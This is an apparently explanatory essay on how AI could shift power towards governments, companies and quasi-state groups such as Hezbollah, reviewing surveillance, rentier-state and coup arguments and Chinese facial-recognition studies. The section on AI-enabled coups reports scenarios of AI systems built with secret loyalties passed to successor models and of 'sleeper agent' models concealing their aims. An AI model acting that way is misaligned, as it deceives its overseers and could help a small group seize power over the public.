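# AI, state power and organisations that provide public services outside the state

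## What are quasi-state organisations, and what has AI to do with them?

A quasi-state organisation is a body that performs several functions of a state, such as policing, taxing or providing welfare, without being recognised as one. Hezbollah, the Shia movement in Lebanon, is a much-studied case. Norton's *Hezbollah* (2018) describes it as a hybrid of militia, political party and provider of social services and public works. Rebel armies, criminal gangs and chartered trading companies have performed similar functions elsewhere.

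Artificial intelligence matters here because much of governing is skilled routine work, such as keeping records, assessing borrowers, teaching classes, reading scans and watching camera feeds. Software that does this work cheaply could let a government control people more closely with fewer staff. It could also let a company, a religious movement or an armed group offer services that it could never have staffed before. Both forecasts assume that the cost of this work will fall.

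### Force and services

Most accounts of the state begin with a lecture given in Munich in 1919 by the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state as the human community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a given territory. Other people, such as security guards and parents, may use force there only as far as the state permits. Weber defined the state by its means rather than its purposes because political bodies have at some time taken on almost every task, and he could find none that all states perform and only states perform.

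A state is an organisation that successfully claims the sole right to authorise force in a territory. It usually taxes and provides services there too, but providing services is not part of the definition. A government that ran no schools would still be a state if nobody else could lawfully arrest people, and a charity would not become a state by running every school in the country. For centuries, churches ran much of Europe's schooling and nursing while kings controlled the armies.

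People nevertheless tend to expect the two functions from the same institution. *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar's 2023 book on AI and synthetic biology, calls this the "grand bargain". Citizens accept the state's monopoly of force and in return expect it to provide order and public services. If that is even roughly why people accept the monopoly, an outside organisation that runs good clinics where the government runs bad ones is competing with the state for people's allegiance as well as for patients.

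### Which benefits a provider can withhold

Economists define a public good narrowly, as a good that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. National defence is the standard example. An air-defence battery protects tax evaders as well as taxpayers, and an extra resident in the city does not reduce anyone else's protection. A club good is a shared benefit that a group can reserve for its members and withdraw from those who leave, such as a burial fund that pays only for the burials of one congregation's members. "Public service" is a looser, political term for a service that government commonly provides or guarantees, such as state schooling, whether or not it is a public good in the economist's sense.

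A provider can refuse credit, schooling or healthcare to a particular person, though some of the benefit still spills over to others (vaccinated children protect their unvaccinated neighbours). A political movement can therefore use these services to reward its followers, which it cannot do with clean air because its opponents breathe it too. Global Challenges' *Hybrid Political Orders in Urban Settings* lists education, microcredit and health among the services that Hezbollah came to offer in Beirut's southern suburbs, tied to its cause of resistance.

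Governments can do the same. A ministry that can identify each recipient can also cut off individual recipients, and better records let it do so more precisely.

### From a private clinic to a state within a state

A doctor who owns a clinic in a poor suburb ordinarily holds a licence from the health ministry and charges fees. Patients who dislike the clinic can go elsewhere, and a court hears any claim for negligence. If the ministry starts paying the doctor to treat local residents, sets the charges and reserves the right to end the arrangement, the doctor becomes a government contractor. The clinic is still private property, but the government now directs the service.

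A parallel provider is a non-state organisation that offers, without government direction, a service people would otherwise seek from government. By this definition, a fee-charging clinic near an overcrowded public hospital is a parallel provider, and so is a church school. Nearly all parallel providers are politically harmless, and the few that have political weight differ from the rest in degree.

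Scale is the most visible part of it. If one clinic in a thousand closes, the health ministry can absorb its patients. But Flanigan and Abdel-Samad, writing some time after Lebanon's 2004 municipal elections, judged that Hezbollah's network of health and social-service providers far exceeded the capacity of the Lebanese state. A government in that position cannot shut the network down without leaving people untreated.

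An organisation's size matters less when people don't depend on it. A supermarket chain may feed half a city, but its customers can shop elsewhere. A kidney patient who can get dialysis only from a political movement has no alternative, and will think hard before criticising the movement in public.

The provider may also make its own rules. It may decide who deserves treatment, require certain conduct from the families it helps, or have its own judges settle disputes. Many clubs and religious bodies do some of this under the general law. An organisation becomes a quasi-state organisation when it also polices or taxes, and has armed men who can enforce its rules or keep the ministry's inspectors out. It is a state within a state if it operates inside a recognised state and does not answer to that state's government. A militia that polices and taxes a province on the government's orders is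 not a state within a state, because it still answers to the government.

Real organisations fit these terms imperfectly. Hezbollah is often called a "state within a state", but the phrase suggests a sealed enclave, and Hezbollah has held seats in parliament and cabinet. Khatib (2021), in *How Hezbollah holds sway over the Lebanese state*, calls it a hybrid actor that enjoys legitimacy from the state and works both inside and outside it. Chatham House, the London policy institute that published the paper, says Hezbollah takes no orders from the Lebanese state but receives legitimacy from it for helping to defend the country, and so acquires power without responsibility. The Century Foundation's *Hybrid Actors* uses the term more generally for armed groups that sometimes work with the state and sometimes compete with it.

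"Quasi-state" can mislead because some scholars also apply it to recognised governments that barely function. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of John A. Hall's *Nations, States and Empires* uses it this way for post-colonial states in Africa that lack capacity. Hezbollah, by contrast, does much of what a state does without being recognised as one.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

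An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. As of December 2026, the best agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in November 2026. Customers use such models through the developer, who can cut off their access, whereas anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories and are some months behind the leading models.

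### Concentration and fragmentation at once

Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI; Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. "The Future of Nations", chapter 11 of their book, contains their argument about quasi-state organisations. They argue that AI and related technologies will both centralise and decentralise power. They expect vast new enterprises and stronger authoritarian governments, but also expect groups and movements to gain the means to live outside traditional social structures.

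*The Coming Wave* argues that almost every basic technology gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads widely. The internet made it cheap to broadcast information. AI makes it cheap to act on information, according to a passage reproduced in SuperSummary's guide to the book, and the ability to act is a form of power. Any organisation that already has a goal and some money can therefore do more with them, whether it is a secret police force or a village co-operative.

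As evidence that power is concentrating in companies, *The Coming Wave* cites a "superstar" effect, in which the top 10 percent of global firms take 80 percent of total profits. Suleyman expects some corporations to "grow beyond the size and reach of many nation-states". Manney's (2025) review quotes the book's supporting claim that companies already control the largest clusters of AI processors, the best models and most robotics capacity. The historical parallel is the British East India Company, a private firm that ruled much of India. On governments, the book argues that earlier totalitarian regimes wanted complete control but lacked the tools for it, and that this limit may no longer hold.

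Hezbollah is a contrasting example. According to survival8's *The Future of Nations (Ch11)* (2026), a blogger's summary of the chapter, the book presents it as a hybrid that operates as a state within a state, and suggests that cheap solar power, AI tutors and automated manufacturing could make such hybrids more common. In lines that SuperSummary quotes, the book describes the end point as a "neo-medieval" patchwork of small and varied polities. It compares this patchwork to the city-states of northern Italy, which produced the Renaissance and fought one another constantly.

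### What the argument leaves unproved

The book's predictions about the technology have held up well. Suleyman wrote in 2023 that AI looked set to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years, and a jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on paid freelance work in thirteen months is roughly the kind of progress he had in mind. The political claims need separate support. Most of them are explicitly conjecture ("I think we'll see", "could"), and Suleyman admits to a technologist's bias on whether any of this matters. He was less guarded in his *Time* essay *How the AI Revolution Will Reshape the World*, which opens by announcing the greatest redistribution of power in history.

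Profit shares are weak evidence about who governs, because a very rich firm can still pay its taxes, obey the courts and lose its licence. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets a more demanding test for the extreme case. AI must enable a small group to acquire power, the group must use that power to disempower most people severely, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The paper reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures suit the book's purpose much better than profit shares do, but they bear only on the first part of the test, and the governments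 that host the data centres still control the police.

The Hezbollah example has a different weakness. Hezbollah built its schools and clinics long before modern AI existed, so its history proves that a hybrid organisation is possible but gives little evidence about whether cheap AI would produce more of them. The Century Foundation also observes that hybrid actors depend on state sponsorship and draw on the tools of state power. A community with solar panels and an AI tutor has neither a patron nor an army. It might manage without the government for some purposes, but it would be far from able to defy it. The forecast of fragmentation conflates self-sufficient enclaves with armed hybrids, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

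The prediction that power will both concentrate and fragment is hard to test, because either a stronger dictatorship or a stronger militia would confirm it. Its best defence is that the internet has already had a similar effect. In *Containing AI In Open Societies*, Gardels quotes the book's account of how the internet created a few giants and "a million tribes": everyone can sell niche products, but there is only one Amazon. This precedent seems to favour concentration, though, because the small sellers gained customers but stayed dependent on Amazon's site. For AI to fragment political authority, small groups would need tools that no giant can switch off, so open-weight models matter more to the case for fragmentation than the most capable models do.

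Captain Brad Worley, in Air University Press' review of *The Coming Wave*, finds both the surveillance state and the new East India Company plausible, but complains that the book overstates the threat and overlooks incremental adaptation. The complaint is fair, because a health ministry that used AI to improve its own clinics would strengthen the grand bargain without dramatic change. Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave*, add that professional historians would call the wave metaphor simplistic.

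In their review of *The Coming Wave*, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) note that Suleyman relies on the nation-state to contain advanced technology. But if almost anyone will eventually be able to use the most advanced American or Chinese technology, they argue, no single state can expect to contain it alone. They conclude that containment has to be international and that states would have to give up some sovereignty. Suleyman and Bhaskar are at least aware of the problem, since they expect the bargain behind the nation-state to come under immense strain just when people need such institutions most.

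## How could AI let a government rule with fewer willing helpers?

Even a dictator needs people to read intercepted messages, guard checkpoints and keep the register of prisoners, and any of them may do the job badly, take a bribe or stay at home. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, because the person who gives the orders (the principal) can't fully control the people who carry them out (the agents). In *Artificial intelligence and digital repression*, Feldstein lists cheaper surveillance and less dependence on disloyal agents among the main advantages AI offers autocrats.

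Elected governments depend on helpers as well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states have served their people fairly well partly because they needed them. Governments needed workers, officials, taxpayers and soldiers, and relied on most people to obey the law without constant coercion. If AI takes over this work, a government can do without people's cooperation. Competition with other states and the wish to save money on administration would push governments towards this even if no ruler planned it.

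### Cheaper monitoring

Legibility is the extent to which an authority has records of people and their activities that it can read and act on. The political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott popularised the term in *Seeing Like a State*. A government can regulate only what it can measure, so states have long kept registers of births, deaths, land and income. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the idea to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks, though much of what the paper describes needs far less capable AI.

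The first step is to combine records held by different organisations. A tax office holds a shopkeeper's declared income, a bank holds her payments and a phone company holds her movements. An investigator with access to all three could compare them in a few days, but no government could afford to do that for every shopkeeper. Software that reads scanned forms and matches misspelt names makes the comparison cheap enough to run on everyone. According to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, China's Communist Party is gathering data from public and private sources and using it to build systems that control the whole population.

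If a city has 10,000 cameras and one person can watch ten screens at once, watching them all day and night would take 4,200 people on 40-hour weeks. This is why police normally look at footage only after someone has reported a crime. Bullock and colleagues expect AI models to analyse such feeds continually. They also expect cheaper monitoring to lead governments to enforce existing rules more strictly and to monitor activities that nobody monitored before.

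The result could be what Bullock and colleagues call "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities consistently punish minor breaches that they used to overlook. For example, human drivers regularly roll through stop signs when the junction is empty, and traffic officers use their discretion about it. When Tesla's driving software did the same, regulators could see every rolling stop, and in 2022 the company had to recall the software. Legislators wrote many rules on the assumption that officials would enforce them loosely, so strict enforcement of those rules could be oppressive. Bullock and colleagues also see a benefit in automated enforcement, because it would expose bad laws and press legislators to rewrite them.

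A ruler probably gains more from detecting every offence and punishing selectively than from punishing every offence, and selective punishment needs fewer police and courts. Most adults probably break some rule on parking, tax or building permits every year or two. An official who can look up every breach by a named person can prosecute a critic for a genuine offence and leave the critic's neighbours alone.

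Officials must still act on the offences that AI detects. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation in which software identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department nevertheless followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so. People can also use AI to hide, with synthetic identities or complex financial structures, and billions of AI agents acting for their users might overwhelm the record-keepers. The paper calls this a "legibility arms race". The race would be uneven, because money launderers will work hard to stay hidden, while most people pay by card, carry a phone and won't change their habits until they have a reason to be afraid.

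### Orders that people can refuse

Under its zero-covid policy, China gave residents a colour-coded health status on their phones, and a red code could stop the holder from travelling. In 2022, when depositors in Henan province tried to travel to a protest over a banking scandal, local officials reportedly turned their codes red. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) cites the case as political manipulation of a public-health system. It is also an example of a government needing fewer willing helpers, because stopping the depositors by force would have taken police at many stations, and some of those police might have had savings in the same banks.

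Large undertakings have usually needed the consent of many people. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that anyone who needs a large workforce has to convince it that the work is at least acceptable. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government's need for willing security forces protects the public in two ways. If the government does too much harm to the communities it recruits from, its soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

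Civil servants and judges have a less visible form of the same power, because someone has to decide how to apply even a rigid law. A clerk who thinks an eviction is cruel can delay the paperwork for a month. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems that draft laws and decide cases to reduce this discretion, and perhaps to make the law too complex for people to use without an AI system of their own.

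In a simple model, an order is more likely to succeed when it needs fewer people. Suppose n people must all carry out an order for it to succeed, and each independently refuses with probability q. The order then succeeds with probability (1 − q)^n. If q is 5%, an order that needs 20 people succeeds about 36% of the time. If machines replace 18 of them, the figure rises to about 90%. To bring it back to 36%, the two remaining people would each have to refuse 40% of the time, eight times as often as before.

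In the model, one person's refusal has no effect on anybody else's, which is seldom true among soldiers. Suppose instead that nobody would refuse anything on nine days in ten, and that on the tenth, perhaps after a massacre, each person refuses with probability 0.5. The average probability of refusal is still 0.05. Over all ten days, an order that needs 20 people succeeds about 90% of the time and one that needs two people succeeds 92.5% of the time, so automation makes little difference on average. On the tenth day, however, the order that needs 20 people has about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, while the one that needs two has a one-in-four chance. A large staff may therefore be a very strong check in a crisis even if it is a weak check on routine abuses, which the simple formula does not show.

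Under the formula, any one person's refusal is also enough to stop the action. In practice, commanders can replace someone who refuses, and a ruler who needs only two operators can pick the two most loyal people in the country.

A thousand drones running the same model would tend to obey or refuse together, so in counting the helpers a government needs, they are closer to one decision-maker than to a thousand. Whether they ever refuse depends on how the developers trained the model. A model trained to reject unlawful orders could be a firmer check than a frightened conscript, but one trained to obey the president would be no check at all. Automation also creates some new helpers who can refuse, such as the technicians who repair the drones and the companies that update their software.

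China has one of the most sophisticated digital surveillance systems in history, but it still relies heavily on people. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, describe a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations behind the cameras and databases. They think AI may matter more to governments that never built such a network and can now buy key components of a surveillance system ready-made.

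### Taking power with machines

Refusal also protects a country against people who want to seize power. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could let people seize power without winning soldiers over.

A leader might get AI systems that are openly loyal to him. In one of the report's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers need not be conspiring with him. They train the robots to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first, so the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances.

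The head of an AI company who had replaced the staff with obedient AI systems could also order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, and eventually into systems that the military buys. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, although Forethought said in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to detect. A small group might instead keep the best AI to itself and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan an otherwise conventional coup. Any of these plots might need only part of the armed forces, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

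All this is a forecast. Forethought's April 2025 report assumed capabilities far beyond those of the time, including AI that surpasses top experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Software agents have improved since then, but this is more relevant to the assumptions about strategy and hacking than to those about robots.

The part about military design is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on exotic technology. The military AI systems that Forethought describes follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping them within the law. To preserve the check that soldiers now provide, an autonomous system would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insists is legal. Commanders have good reason not to want this, since the system might also refuse a lawful order during a battle.

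Seizing a capital is also easier than running a country. In 1920 the leaders of the Kapp Putsch took Berlin but gave up within days, after workers went on strike and civil servants refused to cooperate. Forethought argues that AI workers could replace the strikers. That would require automating the power stations, ports and ministries as well as the army. A plotter who had automated only the army would still need human engineers to keep working.

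### Revenue without taxpayers

A government that does not live off people's taxes has less reason to keep them content. *Politics of the resource curse*, a review by the political scientist Michael Ross, credits Mahdavy with the modern meaning of "rentier state". In 1970 Mahdavy defined it as a state that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. A rent here is income from controlling something scarce, such as an oilfield. Beblawi's stricter 1987 definition adds that the money goes directly to the state and that only a few people help generate it.

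A ruler who depends on income tax has to keep taxpayers productive, which requires schools, roads and reliable courts, and the taxpayers may demand a say in return. A ruler with enough oil revenue can do without most of this and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Some writers on AI expect the same to happen when AI replaces most human labour, and call it the "intelligence curse". Companies would profit from AI systems rather than employees, governments would tax those companies rather than wages, and neither would gain much from educating people or keeping them healthy. Hadshar makes a version of this argument, as do Kulveit and colleagues. Rich countries are still a long way from this. In 2022 corporate taxes of all kinds supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

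AI profits would only partly fit Beblawi's definition. Few people would have to work to generate the money, but it would go first to private companies, often domestic ones, and the government would have to tax them to get it. Their owners can bargain, lobby and move abroad, so a government might come to depend on a few firms instead of millions of taxpayers.

The evidence on oil is disputed. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe many hundreds of books and articles on the subject. In many of these, scholars argue that oil makes a state more likely to have an autocratic government, a weak bureaucracy, civil conflict and slow growth. But oil states differ from other states in many ways, and researchers who compare countries may mistake the effects of those differences for effects of oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long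 periods, some of them back to the nineteenth century, and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil had not made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did begin to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over profits that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, the harm depends on the state receiving the profits, and a government that only taxes AI companies would receive less than one that owns its oilfields.

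The effect of a windfall may also depend on the institutions in place when it arrives. In a formal model in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013), leaders who face few limits on their power before a windfall have little incentive to create any afterwards. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. By this reasoning, a democracy should be more likely to survive an AI windfall than a dictatorship would be to move towards democracy after one.

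Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had slightly over $8,000 per person in natural resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and both had long-serving autocrats who took power in the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that public policy in such states reflects what the ruling elite sees as a threat to its survival.

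Oman shows that a ruler without taxpayers need not neglect his people. But Omanis still could not vote the sultan out, so the example does not disprove the claim that people have less say under such a ruler. Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers are generous because they fear unrest. If so, AI that makes unrest easier to suppress would remove their reason to be generous.

In democracies, voting protects people even when they pay little tax. Retired people, for example, pay little tax on wages, but many democracies treat them generously because they vote in large numbers. The intelligence curse could take hold in a democracy only if elections lost much of their power. Hadshar thinks this might happen if change comes too fast for election cycles and if misinformation and lobbying distort the vote.

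### Finding a thousand organisers

A government that wants to suppress opposition has to find it first. In a country of 10 million people where 1,000 are organising protests, a surveillance system might catch 99% of the organisers and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. It would produce 990 correct alarms and 99,990 false ones, so only about one person in a hundred on its list would be an organiser. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. Organisers are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

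A lawful police force can do very little with such a list. A 1% chance that someone is guilty would not normally justify a search warrant, let alone an arrest. If an officer needed one working day to check each name, checking the whole list would keep about 460 officers busy for a year, and people who were wrongfully searched could sue.

A repressive police force can act against everyone the system flags. It can cancel 101,000 passports or send 101,000 warnings without proving anything to a judge. The threat would still deter people from organising, because the system is 99 times as likely to flag an organiser as to flag anyone else. A person who gives up organising therefore greatly reduces their risk of punishment, even though nearly everyone punished is innocent.

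Anastasopoulos and Lian think that false alarms hurt autocrats more than this suggests. Every predictive system needs a threshold for labelling someone a risk, and they call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low threshold flags innocent people, who become resentful and learn that obedience won't protect them, and it produces more alerts than the security services can handle. A high threshold misses real opponents. Having people check each alert reduces mistakes but loses the speed and scale that made AI attractive. They conclude that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events.

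That conclusion is too strong because it assumes a fixed error rate. Suppose the police gave everyone on the list a second test that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes. About 980 organisers and 1,000 other people would remain, so roughly half the names would be right. AI agents could do much of this checking, which would otherwise take hundreds of officers. In practice, the two tests would make some of the same mistakes. A plumber who has worked in three organisers' flats looks suspicious in both his phone records and his payments, so a second test of the same kind of data would remove fewer false alarms than the calculation implies.

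Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing when they distinguish screening from identification. AI can confirm who someone is when the police already have a suspect, but it is far less reliable at picking out dangerous people from millions of strangers. A secret police force that has the organisers' names from an informer can use AI to follow them, and has much less need to screen ten million other people.

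### Bad information at the top

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI could damage an autocracy by feeding its leaders bad information. Democratic leaders learn from elections, opposition parties and a free press when a policy has failed. Autocrats punish such criticism and so hear less of it. They may use machine learning to find out what people think without letting them say it in public, but the data are unreliable because frightened citizens hide their opinions and officials report what their superiors want to hear. A model trained on such data tends to repeat the leader's own assumptions and make them seem mathematically objective. The leader acts on them, and nobody outside the system can safely point out the mistake.

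Farrell, Newman and Wallace give Chinese examples of the underlying problem. China had built an online disease-reporting system after the SARS outbreak of 2003, but when covid appeared, officials in Wuhan did not use it and punished the doctor who first reported the disease. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials pushed people out of their village homes and into city flats to improve the figures. Neither case depended on AI, but the three writers expect AI to make such failures harder to notice and to create new ones. For example, if police train a system to find dissidents from past arrest records, it will flag people from groups the police already distrust, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions.

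In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell later described these arguments as plausibility claims and pointed to a quantitative test by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of Yang's paper, which used an AI experiment and a dataset on censorship in China. AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression, because people who watch their words leave less useful information in the training data. Accuracy suffered most during crises. This is direct evidence for part of the argument, though it concerns how well AI detects forbidden speech, not how well leaders make decisions.

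Repression can also worsen the advice a ruler gets from people. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine?*, a paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models a dictator for whom repression reduces the immediate threat to his rule but makes losing power worse for him. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes a disastrous decision more likely. AI might ease this problem, since software could be both obedient and competent, but only if the ruler let it report bad news and believed it.

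Even so, a ruler who is badly mistaken about what people think can still know where they are, because few people can fake their phone location, payments and face every day. A government needs accurate information about wages, harvests and public opinion to govern well, but it can arrest someone with little more than a name and an address. An autocracy could therefore make worse and worse decisions and still be good at suppressing people who object, and its subjects would suffer from the mistakes before the ruler did.

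Autocrats can also borrow data from freer countries. In Yang's experiment, such data partly repaired the censorship system, and Yang and a co-author argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable for the AI that autocracies use for repression. The objection is also partly out of date. In 2022 Farrell, Newman and Wallace described AI that carries lessons from one context to another as an unsolved problem, but general-purpose models now do this routinely, so a government no longer has to train every system on its own distorted records.

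None of this gives a ruler reliable warning of a revolt, and replacing people with machines could remove one of the better sources of warning. A police chief who says his officers won't fire on a crowd is telling the ruler how far discontent has spread. A ruler who has replaced those officers with drones can order the drones to fire, and may not learn until much later how many people had turned against him.

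## What has AI changed in state control so far?

Most of the statistical evidence on whether AI helps a government keep control comes from China, where researchers can read police contracts for facial recognition and local protests are frequent enough to analyse. In the best-known study, *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest leads the police to buy this technology, whether it then reduces unrest, and whether its suppliers become more inventive.

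### Facial recognition and protest in China

The economists measured unrest using GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. It lists 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure police purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched the suppliers to 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies. This left 28,023 contracts from police forces and other security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The economists then tracked each prefecture, the administrative unit below a province, quarter by quarter.

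When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), police contracts for facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. This pattern alone would not prove that unrest caused the purchases, since a factory closure, for example, might both anger workers and change what the local government buys.

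The economists therefore used the weather to predict unrest. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether anyone protests in a particular city, but it has no obvious direct effect on police contracts three months later. An algorithm picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with one another and with whether there was unrest elsewhere. When the economists counted only the unrest predicted this way, the effect on police purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

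It is harder to measure what facial recognition does to unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues looked instead at how different places reacted to the same kind of weather. If facial recognition works, weather that favours protest should produce less unrest where the police already own more of it. They estimated this equation:

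Unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × Weather + β₃ × (Weather × AI) + other factors

Here AI is the stock of police facial-recognition contracts up to the previous quarter, and Weather is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. The coefficient β₂ measures how strongly the weather drives unrest in a place with an average stock of contracts, and β₃ measures how much a larger stock changes this effect.

The estimates were about 0.92 for β₂ and −0.23 for β₃. In a prefecture with an average stock, an extra standard deviation of protest weather added 0.92 standard deviations of unrest. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same weather added 0.69, a quarter less. When the economists used a combined measure of facial recognition and cameras, the corresponding figures were 0.91 and 0.34. Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest.

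The estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise. In two of the four versions that Beraja and colleagues ran, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Police purchases, unlike the weather, are a choice, and a force that buys facial recognition may also recruit more informers. The economists tested several explanations of this kind. Facial recognition in schools, hospitals and public banks made no significant difference to unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern-minded local government. Past unrest and local leaders' promotion prospects did not explain it either. Informers remain a possible explanation, because no public contract records them.

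The figure of a quarter applies only to unrest that varies with the weather, so it does not mean that facial recognition prevented a quarter of all protests in China. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

The study also has some evidence on whether AI lets a government rule with fewer helpers. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new officers had desk jobs. This fits the forecast, though hiring fewer officers is far from being able to do without them.

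### What the suppliers gained

Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts can increase innovation in an autocracy. Economists have usually expected autocracies to be bad at innovation, because a ruler who can seize a successful company gives people less reason to build one. The study followed companies whose first government contract was with the police in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these companies had produced about ten more software products than expected, a rise of 49%, and about five of the ten were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before the contract.

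The likely reason is that a company working for the police gets access to huge amounts of street video, and software trained on this video can also recognise customers in a shop. To check whether any government contract would have helped as much, the economists compared these companies with ones whose first contract, in a similarly restless prefecture, came from a government body outside the security services. The police suppliers produced more in most versions of the comparison. They were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, in an industry where very few companies export.

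Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can reinforce each other, but they tested each direction of this effect separately. They measured innovation by counting software products, which they admit are mostly small inventions, and did not test whether the extra software made later police systems better at preventing protest.

### Later studies of protest in China

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, supports the distinction between cameras and facial recognition with data on far more protests. It compares the locations of 136,330 protests with those of cameras that software found in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Camera density alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. In the most heavily watched places, cameras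 reduced protest within about 200 metres, but some protests seem to have moved a block or two away.

The researchers' explanation is that people avoid cameras they can see, while facial recognition lets the police identify organisers before a protest grows. This is plausible and matches the earlier finding that AI helps police more when they have a known suspect than when they are screening strangers. But the city-level result is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the weather comparison in *AI-tocracy*.

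AI can also make human helpers work harder. Chinese cities employ grid workers, who each watch over a small area, visit households and settle disputes. A grid worker can easily skip a patrol or invent a report. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by a team under Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, which examined 51,611 government contracts and found significantly fewer protests in cities that digitally monitored their grid workers. The workers carry phones that track their movements, and must upload live photos to prove they are on patrol. The government still needs these workers, but monitoring makes it much harder for them to disobey quietly.

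Grid workers also do things that a camera can't. In Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes*, a researcher who interviewed grid workers in China reports that having more of them made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, while having more cameras did not. The workers know what a neighbourhood is angry about and can promise residents that somebody will deal with it. Their employers value this work and deduct two to five points when a worker fails to settle a complaint, compared with one point for not keeping patrol records.

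### Sales to other governments

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,636 surveillance-AI deals from 2008 to 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China was the seller in 250 deals and the United States in 215. American companies sold mostly to mature democracies, while Chinese sales were split almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries.

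Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, their chance of buying from China that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. They had not been buying more in the years before the unrest. The pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States.

It is much less clear whether the equipment then kept rulers in power. The quality of elections fell in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues do not treat this as an effect of the technology. A government that has decided to increase its control may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Beraja and colleagues also report that one of 21 heavier importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 lighter importers. These numbers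 are very small, and if imports made no difference, the heavier importers would still have one or none of the six transitions by chance about one time in nine.

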